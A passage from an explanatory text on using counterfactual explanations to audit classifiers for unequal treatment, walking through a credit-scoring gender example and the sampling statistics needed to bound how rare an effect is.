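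DECE's second scenario is an audit of this kind. The classifier is a network trained on the credit records of 1,000 people. The user selects people who want to borrow less than 6,000 DM for under 40 months, and finds that 22 of the 550 men in this group have counterfactuals that change their gender to female. Many of these men have good jobs and savings and want to buy a car, so the user compares men and women with that profile. The classifier approves all 56 men and 29 of the 30 women.

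The counterfactuals suggest that the classifier treats men and women differently, although their treatment looks almost the same from these decisions alone. It refuses the men only when the amount of credit exceeds 10,000 DM, but it can refuse the women at less than 6,000 DM. The best argument for looking at crossing points in an audit is that they can reveal unequal treatment before it affects many actual decisions. The size of the difference is less certain. The user chose this profile because gender mattered there, so it is weak evidence about applicants in general.

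It is much harder to show that a classifier is free of an effect than to show that it has one. In the scenario, 4% of the men had such a counterfactual. An auditor who examined 20 of the 550 men at random would have a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) of finding none of these counterfactuals. With 100 men, the chance would fall to about 2%. If 300 randomly chosen queries show no effect, the auditor can be 95% confident that the effect occurs in less than 1% of cases like them. This bound doesn't require a smooth boundary, but it applies only to the population that the queries came from, and a rare effect could still be concentrated in one small group.

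The test also has to change the suspected feature directly. A search for the shortest series may leave gender unchanged because a smaller loan flips the decision more easily, just as the series from (0, 0) left b unchanged. With a table of applicants, the auditor only has to switch the entry for gender in every row and count how many decisions change. This doesn't require a series, although a series can also show how close the other decisions are to flipping. With photographs, the auditor needs a generator that changes perceived gender and nothing else, so the generator's errors can affect the audit's results.

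Finally, an audit like the gender check on the smile classifier finds only what someone already suspects. Browsing many series can raise new suspicions, as it did for the medical student who noticed the role of pregnancies in the diabetes predictions.
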